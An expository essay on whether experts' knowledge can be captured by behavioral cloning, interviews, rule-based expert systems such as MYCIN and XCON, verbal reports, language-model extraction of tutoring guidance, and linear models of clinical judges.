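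A stock is different, because if public information reliably predicted its future value, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition too. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

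People who lack skill may feel just as sure of themselves as experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he stayed just as confident about the next case. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct. They think experts are much better at noticing when something in a situation breaks a familiar pattern than at noticing when their own judgment has no sound basis.

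Expertise can also be uneven within one profession. James Shanteau's review found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

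The fire commanders reached the limits of their experience when a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in midwinter and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. None of the local chiefs had seen anything like it. They had no prototype to match it to, so they argued over their options and spent all of the third day planning. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. They knew they had no ready answer and called in outside consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what to do. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the consultants' help.

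A record of decisions doesn't show whether the people who made them met the two conditions. Behavioral cloning can copy a stockbroker's choices as easily as a nurse's, but the stockbroker's choices may have little knowledge behind them to preserve.

People may also become worse at noticing anomalies when they work alongside an automated system. Kahneman and Klein want humans to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, partly because changing conditions may make the algorithm obsolete. They also cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showing that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A hospital might rely on a radiologist to notice when a tool that reads chest X-rays is given an unfamiliar kind of film, even though working with the tool makes the radiologist less likely to look closely.

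### Expectations that leave no trace

Behavioral cloning copies only the expert's actions. In Klein's model, recognizing a situation gives the expert other things besides an action, including expectations about what will happen next. These expectations are usually correct, and when they are, the expert carries on and the record contains nothing unusual.

Suppose two commanders spray water on similar fires. The first is watching for the smoke to turn white and would rethink the attack if it didn't. The second has only learned to spray water at smoke. If the smoke turns white at both fires, both commanders keep spraying, and the records of their actions are the same. An observer could tell them apart only at a fire where the smoke didn't turn white.

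Such cases are rare. Klein and colleagues found that a mismatch made the commander reassess the situation or change the plan at three of 156 decision points. An imitator that ignored those three mismatches but otherwise agreed with the commanders would still match 98 percent of their decisions, yet it would have kept the captain's crew in the house. The interviewers deliberately chose difficult incidents, so mismatches probably make up a smaller share of decisions in everyday work.

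When events violate an expert's expectations, the record may not contain what the expert noticed. The captain felt the heat through his open ear flaps and noticed the quiet. A log of radio messages and equipment would show only that a crew sprayed water for a few minutes and then left.

A fuller record could preserve some of the missing information. If it included video of what followed each action, a model trained to predict the next few seconds might learn that smoke turns white when water reaches a fire, and could then flag dark smoke as unexpected. But behavioral cloning trains a model to predict the commander's next move, so learning how smoke should behave reduces the model's error only if it improves that prediction. That knowledge is unlikely to help much in the many fires where the smoke turns white and the commander carries on.

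## Expert systems and the attempt to write expertise down as rules

A record of actions may leave out what experts expect and why they act, but one can ask them. Builders of expert systems did so in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge people have written into it, usually as if-then rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, part of a history of the expert system MYCIN by the team that built it, credits the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of getting an expert's knowledge into a program.

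### From interview to rule

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It grew out of meetings at Stanford in the early 1970s between Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, and two specialists, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Shortliffe quickly turned the rules from each meeting into a working program so the group could see what the rules implied. The team had considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but Cohen and Axline found rules easier to understand and criticize.

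According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the same history, the hardest part came at the start, when the engineer had to help the expert name the field's concepts and the relations between them. The words experts use with novices were probably not precise enough for the program. After that, the expert told the engineer which rule to add or change, and the engineer made the change and reran old cases to check that the program still handled them correctly. The expert then tried new cases until something went wrong, and they repeated the process.

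*Interaction with Expert*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example of such a correction. A 17-year-old girl had a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. The program ranked lung cancer first, but she had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. In the interview, the physician agreed that lung cancer fitted her symptoms but said that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The engineers then added rules that used age to exclude certain cancers.

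### An inference in MYCIN

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives this rule, put here in plainer words:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

Gram-negative describes how a bacterium reacts to a laboratory stain, aerobic means it grows in oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true) that the expert attached to the conclusion.

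MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to establish. To classify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about an organism's class and checked their conditions. If it lacked a piece of information, it looked for other rules that could supply it, and asked the physician if they failed. In Shortliffe's example, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly likely (0.8) and aerobic growth less so (0.6). The program takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

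0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4. The program lets it close 40 percent of the remaining gap to certainty:

0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69

If any condition had a factor of 0.2 or less, the program would treat it as unmet and ignore the rule.

A physician could also ask the program why it had asked a question. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, reproduces a consultation in which the program asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. When the physician typed "why", the program displayed a rule for deciding whether the organism was a contaminant. After two more "whys", it displayed the rules that linked contamination to whether the patient had a significant disease, and so to whether the organism needed treatment. A policy learned by behavioral cloning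 has no such list of rules to display. But MYCIN's explanations did not include the biology that made its rules true.

The certainty factors were harder to interpret. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that a factor could combine the strength of the evidence with the danger of missing a disease and the doubts of whoever wrote the rule. *Pseudomonas*, for instance, often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule for burned patients gave it extra weight. A label on an X-ray leaves out the radiologist's goals, whereas goals did influence MYCIN's advice, although nobody could separate them from the rest of the number.

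The team also argued about whether evidence could be added up in this way. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, assigned factors such as 0.05 and 0.1 to many small clues and relied on the program to combine them. William Clancey objected that nobody could weigh a clue without considering the whole case. If a patient's chart showed steroids that made no sense for her condition, an expert would want to know why a doctor had prescribed them, but the program might just count them as further evidence of a fungal infection. Yu replied that his clues were independent. Clancey's point also fits Klein's fire captain, who became alarmed because the facts did not fit together.

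The exact numbers mattered less in practice than this dispute suggests. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, probably because one drug often works against several organisms. Two systems can therefore prescribe the same drug even when they reach different diagnoses.

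### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Working from the same written summaries, the program, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

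The raters found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN also chose drugs that would have worked against the patient's infection in all ten cases. Three of the Stanford specialists and the treating physicians did the same, although the treating physicians often prescribed more drugs than necessary.

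MYCIN beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings, so the study is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it surpassed them. The raters also disagreed. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Everyone worked from written summaries, so the test began after another physician had examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. Yu and colleagues left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program and whether it would help their patients.

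### XCON's growing rule base

XCON, originally called R1, was more firmly established in everyday work. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, typically about 90 per system, and XCON checked each order, added any missing parts and diagrammed how they all fitted together. McDermott (1981) reports in *R1* that Digital's manufacturing organization had used the program regularly since January 1980. He also describes it as simply recognizing what to do at each step, with little search through alternatives. Klein's fire commanders worked in much the same way, but McDermott could write down the conditions for each of XCON's steps.

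According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a secondary account, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Digital had previously tried to do the job with a conventional program and failed.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but its staff found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

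### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued that an expert system's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and that acquiring this knowledge was the bottleneck in building one. His colleagues had run into this problem in the 1960s while building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. An early version had atomic weights written into its code, so when a chemist needed another element, someone had to rewrite the code. Keeping facts and rules separate from the code made them much easier to edit.

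The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to compare it with similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor. The team had also wrongly assumed that experts could ignore how the program combined rules. *Knowledge Engineering* identifies the slow cycle of writing, testing and correcting rules as one of the main problems in building an expert system. The team wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts with this cycle, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

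The bottleneck also helps explain why systems that did well in a narrow field failed outside it. An expert states a rule with many ordinary conditions in mind, and nobody writes these down until a case such as the 17-year-old's exposes one. In 1975 MYCIN could represent 65 characteristics of patients, cultures, organisms and treatments, and Shortliffe doubted that these covered everything clinically relevant. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use MYCIN as an example of systems that concentrate on a single task, rely mostly on ready-made tactics instead of first principles, and often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if someone told MYCIN about cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it would recommend only an antibiotic, although the patient could die of dehydration before the drug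 killed the bacteria.

Some of MYCIN's rules may not have been valid even for other specialists in the same field. Jan Aikins, a member of the team, said a Stanford professor had warned that infectious disease experts on the East Coast would probably not accept the certainty factors agreed on at Stanford.

### The Dreyfus brothers' five stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, thought the bottleneck had a deeper cause. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that people begin with rules and stop relying on them as they become skilled. They described five stages of this process, using learning to drive as an example.

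A novice driver follows rules that require no experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also responds to cues learned from examples, such as the sound of the engine. By the third stage, competence, the driver has too many cues to handle, so he picks a goal, attends to what matters for it and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver senses at once that he is entering a wet bend too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

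On this account, an expert asked for rules can only go back to the ones he used as a beginner. A program built from those rules will be competent at best, however many interviews the knowledge engineer holds.

The last two stages fit what the fire commanders said about recognizing a situation and acting on it. But the brothers based their stages mainly on descriptions of how people acquire skills, not on experiments that followed learners over time. Their claim about beginners' rules also seems too strong. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses used were missing from the literature, so the nurses can't have learned them as beginners' rules. Interviews can therefore recover more than the brothers allowed, although nobody can tell from an interview how much is still missing. Psychologists have also tested by experiment how accurately experts report their own reasons.

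MYCIN's evaluation also counts against the Dreyfus brothers' prediction that expert systems would fall short of specialists. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the case summaries had already done the part of the work that depends most on perception. That is a fair point about the study, but it narrows the brothers' claim. Rules can sometimes match specialists once people have named the relevant features, and in XCON's field, Digital's parts list already contained those features.

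### The laser that nobody could build from instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap between instructions and skill in physics laboratories. In the early 1970s, he studied British scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had already built one, and other groups had published descriptions. In "The TEA Set" (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory he studied had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories, but such contact did not guarantee success.

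Scientists could not have deliberately passed on some of the missing knowledge because they were unaware of it. For example, the wires between certain components had to be short, but some scientists had built working lasers with short wires before anyone realized that the length mattered. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but normally not how long the wires between them are.

The Dreyfus brothers and Collins both doubted that written rules could convey a skill, but Collins's explanation was more social. He thought that scientists pick up much of what they know by taking part in a community. The short wires also suggest why learning from examples might succeed where written instructions fail. Photographs of working lasers would have shown the wires, and someone who compared enough of them with photographs of lasers that failed might have found the pattern without knowing any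 theory. They could not have found it from circuit diagrams alone.

### When the rules come from examples

The MYCIN team already saw a possible alternative to interviewing experts. *Knowledge Engineering* suggests that programs might learn much of what they need from large collections of hospital or repair records, as long as the terms in those records are adequate for solving the problem. Neural networks depend less on those terms, because they can learn from raw images as well as from named findings.

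The brothers' argument about beginners' rules has little force against such systems, since nobody asks the expert for a rule. They accepted this in their 1988 essay "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", which welcomed neural networks as a sign that a system might become skilled without a theory of its field. Their doubts were about how networks generalize. A network must treat new cases as similar to old ones, but any two cases are similar in countless ways, and the examples alone do not settle which ways matter. The brothers thought people agree on this largely because they have similar bodies, needs and emotions. A network without these might fit every example and then generalize in a way no person would find sensible.

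This part of the argument still applies to learned models. The network in Gillies's example mistakes a slightly altered elephant for a car, so its boundary between similar and different falls where no person would put it. But the brothers' explanation in terms of bodies and needs is less secure, because large language models handle a wide range of everyday situations without a human body. Perhaps they can do this because human writing already reflects many of the similarities that people care about.

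The brothers also thought that learners get beyond competence by caring about the results of their choices. Behavioral cloning has no equivalent. Outcome-based training comes closer, although a reward signal is not evidence that the model cares about anything.

Collins returned to the subject in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). He was impressed by deep learning but argued that a machine could not fully master language unless it became embedded in human society, where people keep changing how they speak and what they count as correct. He was more concerned with whether a machine could keep up with these changes than with whether it could reproduce existing usage.

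Mistakes can also be harder to correct in a model that learns from examples than in a set of written rules. When the program suggested lung cancer for a 17-year-old, the physician could explain the mistake and the engineers could add a rule about age. To fix the same mistake in a cloned model, they might have to find more records of young patients, retrain the model and test whether its other diagnoses had changed.

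## How well experts can report their own reasons

Asking experts for their reasons, as MYCIN's engineers did, can fill the gaps in a record of decisions only if the experts know those reasons. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people know the reasons for their own decisions.

### Reasons that people infer

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a reason, people choose one that seems plausible and mistake it for a memory. In one of their studies, passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

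An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows helps show where such reasons come from. Women read a long file about a woman applying to work as a counselor in a crisis center. The researchers varied five details from one reader to the next: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had been in a serious car accident, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate each detail's actual effect by comparing the ratings of readers who saw it with those of readers who didn't.

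A second group never saw the file and only answered general questions, such as how much a person's good looks would affect their liking for her.

For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For the other ratings, their reports showed little or no agreement with the actual effects, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The people who had not seen the file did about as well as the readers on every rating, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Those beliefs happen to be right about intelligence, so a correct report doesn't show that someone has observed their own thinking.

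Critics later objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never right.

Most of the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's paper were not experts, but it also discusses studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers had asked these experts how heavily they weighed each piece of information, then estimated the actual weights from a series of their judgments. The two sets of weights differed substantially, although almost all the studies found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the experts might simply be repeating rules from their training. If so, a developer who asked them for their reasons would learn little beyond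 what is already in textbooks.

The neonatal nurses don't fit this explanation well, because some of the signs of infection they described were in no textbook, and an outsider probably wouldn't have guessed them.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. In their model, people can report only what has passed through short-term memory, which briefly holds the few things they are attending to. People who think aloud while working put those contents into words, while people who explain a decision afterwards have to retrieve them from long-term memory, which may have kept only some of them. If asked about something they never attended to, people can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the inaccurate reports in Nisbett and Wilson's review came from such questions.

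Talking through a task may change how people think about it. In a study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. Those who talked took about 50 percent longer but solved as many problems. Asking for reasons had a larger effect. Gagné and Smith had people practice the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and required some to give a reason for every move. Those people later solved a harder version in fewer moves and less time. Having to justify their moves apparently made them plan more, so their reasons did not describe how they would otherwise have solved the puzzle.

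The two sides also read an older experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people don't know what led them to a solution. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, which suggests that the hint had passed through short-term memory too quickly to be reported.

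This defense of verbal reports is least helpful for experts working on familiar cases. With practice, the steps of a task become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, so a novice may be able to report a step that an expert can't. Recognition leaves only its result in short-term memory, which would explain why people reading an X-ray can't say what produced their first impression. Asking experts to explain more can also disturb the skill. When psychologists had to explain their clinical judgments as they made them, they took two to three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently.

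By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the radiologists who thought aloud for Rogers and Toonsi gave good evidence of what they were attending to, but not a complete account of how they reached a diagnosis. Klein's fire commanders spoke months or years after the fires, which makes their accounts less reliable. But Klein asked about particular fires, and Ericsson and Simon preferred this to asking how someone generally does a job, because people tend to theorize when asked a general question.

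### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for uncovering the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. Militello's interviews with neonatal nurses are an example. In medicine, analysts typically start with written descriptions and videos of a procedure, then observe and interview experts, check the results until the experts agree, and turn the results into a table or teaching guide.

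Reminders can help experts recall what they do. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers interviewed nine specialists using video clips of coronary bypass operations and identified 137 items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls.

Teachers who describe a procedure unaided leave out a great deal. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note that research in many fields has found that experts omit critical information about their judgments and decisions. Surgical training depends on these descriptions, so trainees may never hear some of what they need to know.

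For an operation on the cricoid cartilage, a ring of cartilage in the throat, the omissions have been large. Measured against a list of 46 steps, surgical experts left out on average:

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 percent of the time. The figure for decisions is based on five steps in one operation, so it may not hold elsewhere. The experts described 20 of the 46 steps unaided and 31 when someone prompted them. They could therefore express much of what they had left out once somebody asked, but about a third of the steps were still missing.

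The true losses could be larger, because analysts often build the full list by combining several experts' accounts, which leaves out any step that none of the experts could describe. A video would show many of the missing actions, but not the decisions behind them.

### Guidance inferred from what tutors wrote

Another approach is to have a language model infer an expert's methods from examples of the expert's work. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026).

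The data are online conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, which Wang and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. They had also asked expert teachers how they would have replied, so the experts' "behavior" is what they wrote about another tutor's pupil rather than a recording of their own lessons.

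Wang and colleagues had separately interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and drawn up a framework with three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best verbal account the experts could give.

For comparison, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the novice and expert replies, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps for a tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise. GPT-4o also wrote two other versions, one based on the conversations but restricted to exactly three steps, and one written without seeing any conversations.

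In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded. Replies based on the eight-step guidance scored an average of 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' framework, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

The second study tested whether the guidance helped people. The researchers preregistered it, filing their plan publicly in advance. They recruited 100 people for each of five conditions, including 30 from a pilot study, and excluded anyone who had tutored mathematics. Everyone saw the same three worked examples. Four groups also received guidance, with explanations of how two of its steps applied to the examples. Each participant then replied to five mistakes drawn at random from 104 conversations.

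GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring. The researchers subtracted each novice's score from the expert's score for the same conversation, so a positive gap means that the expert did better:

| Guidance | Novices analyzed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
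| Experts' three-step framework | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guidance narrowed the gap by 0.52 points more on the 10-point scale than the experts' framework did, a statistically significant difference. It also beat the other three conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the novices' gap with experts runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result does not show that they became as good as experts. The comparison with no guidance is less reliable than the others because the researchers dropped people who failed a question about which steps they had been shown, and the group without guidance had seen no steps. That group lost one person, while the other groups lost between 6 and 15.

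To check GPT-4o's scoring, Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors (four undergraduates and four doctoral students) to rate 40 replies without knowing where they came from. GPT-4o ranked the replies much as the tutors did, with a correlation of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Scoring with Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave similar results in both studies. The scores are reasonable evidence of how tutors would judge the replies, especially for caring, but they do not measure whether a child learned anything.

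### What the tutoring study supports

The most informative comparison is between the two guides that GPT-4o wrote without a limit on steps. It wrote one from its general knowledge alone and the other after seeing the conversations, and novices did 0.57 points better with the second. This suggests that the experts' replies contained usable information that GPT-4o did not apply on its own. However, the novices saw only one version of each guide, so some of the difference could come from the wording.

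It is less clear that the experts left this information out of their framework because they could not express it. Novices' replies were 0.82 points more caring with the eight-step guidance than with the framework, but not significantly more useful. The framework includes encouragement as one option in a long list. The eight-step guidance has the tutor begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". A novice can follow that instruction more easily than choose from a long list, regardless of what the experts knew.

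Another test adds to this doubt. The researchers had GPT-4o write replies using general teaching tips from two university websites, and these scored about as well overall as replies based on the eight steps. They were at least as caring, though less useful. The eight-step guidance was clearly better than the experts' framework on caring and than the general tips on usefulness, but it didn't clearly beat both on either measure.

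Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned the experts' decision patterns instead of copying their style, because guidance based on only one to three conversations worked less well than guidance based on many. But more examples would also help a model pick up a style. The ability to extract useful guidance also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the first study with newer Claude models, the results were largely similar, but with the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' framework worked better.

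None of these tests compared the eight steps with what the experts were thinking when they wrote their replies. GPT-4o was in much the same position as the people in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment who had not read the file. It was given the situation and the response, and supplied a plausible connection between them. Such an account can help a novice even if it isn't the expert's actual reason, and the same caution applies to a language model's explanations of its own answers.

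The experts' framework also includes the tutor's intention, which the eight steps lack. An expert who suggests drawing a picture might want to find out what the child has misunderstood, or might already know and want to explain it. The reply could be the same in either case. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may know what they were trying to do when an observer does not, so it is worth asking experts about their intentions.

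## Why a copy can outperform the expert it copies

Researchers can estimate from an expert's past judgments how heavily the expert weighs each piece of information, as in the studies of clinicians and stockbrokers. Applying those weights to new cases often produces more accurate predictions than the expert makes.

### Models of clinical judges

To model a judge in this way, a researcher describes many cases using the same numerical measures, called cues, and asks the judge to rate each case. Linear regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the ratings. Like behavioral cloning, the method uses only pairs of situation and decision, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the cases turned out.

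According to Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, suggested in 1923 that models of judges' decisions could reveal "what is on the corn judge's mind". In 1960 Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning that a weighted sum can simulate a judge's decisions even if the judge does nothing like adding up weighted cues.

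*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether the models could do better than the judges. Goldberg used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, so Goldberg could check both the psychologists' ratings and their models' predictions against the diagnoses.

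Eighty-six percent of the psychologists were less accurate than the models that copied them. The gain was usually small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model. But when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, and this random variation makes the ratings less accurate. The model avoids this variation by applying the same weights every time.

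### The lens model equation

A model also loses any valid knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. To work out when the gain in consistency outweighs this loss, Goldberg used the lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd had introduced in 1964 and Tucker had reformulated:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is built from correlations:

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
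- **Re** measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues.
- **Rs** measures how well the linear model of the judge predicts the judge's own judgments.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of these two linear formulas. It is high if the judge's weights lead to much the same predictions as the best weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the linear rule in the right direction.

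The judge's model applies its rule perfectly consistently, so Rs is 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

If G is 0.95, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7, the judge's weights are nearly ideal, but the judgments often depart from them. If C is 0, those departures are useless, and the judge's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.40, while the model's is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

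Now suppose C is 0.4, perhaps because the judge knows that two symptoms are harmless separately but dangerous together. The second part of the equation adds about 0.23, so the judge's accuracy rises to 0.63. The model's accuracy is still 0.57 because it has lost this knowledge, which a weighted sum of the symptoms cannot express.

In both examples, the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the judge's judgments (Rs). Someone who had only the judgments could not tell whether the model had removed noise or knowledge. Asking the judge to rate the same cases twice would help, because random errors would not repeat, but only the outcomes can show whether the judge's consistent departures from the model are right.

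Goldberg's psychologists were closer to the first example. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was only 0.08. Departing from their own linear rules lowered their accuracy by about 0.07 and added back a little under 0.05. Many clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any sum of them, but whatever they saw in the patterns helped them only slightly. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, C was 0.19 and the typical psychologist was more accurate than the model, at 0.20 versus 0.13.

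### How little of the judge the model needs

If a model succeeds by applying the expert's policy more consistently, the expert's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974 by building 10,000 models with random weights for each of five studies. They fixed only whether each cue counted for or against the outcome. Dawes gives the average correlations between predictions and true outcomes:

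| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

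The models of the judges beat the judges in every study, but models with random weights did about as well overall as the models of the judges, and models with equal weights always did better. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed little. Such a model can beat an expert while preserving little of the expert's knowledge beyond which cues matter and in which direction.

Choosing and coding information may still be an important part of what the expert knows. Dawes argues that experts are much better at this than at combining the information. In a study by Einhorn, physicians coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did. The formula could replace the physicians' final judgment, but they still had to read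 the biopsies.

The ellipse study also shows why a weighted sum can work well even when it is the wrong kind of rule. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

Models of bank loan officers also outperformed most of the officers, but only after the data were rescaled. Libby asked 43 officers to use five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, against 72 percent for the models of their judgments. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models beat the officers. Rescaling recovered part of what the first models had lost, because it put the ratios in a form that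 a weighted sum could use.

### The broken leg

Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* prompted much of this research, also gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight, based on what is generally true of people like him. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula has no term for them, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home.

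In the lens model, knowing about the broken leg contributes to C because it improves on what the cues alone can predict, but it would barely change C over hundreds of ordinary evenings. Similarly, the fire captain's decision to leave the burning house mattered enormously in one case but would hardly affect an average.

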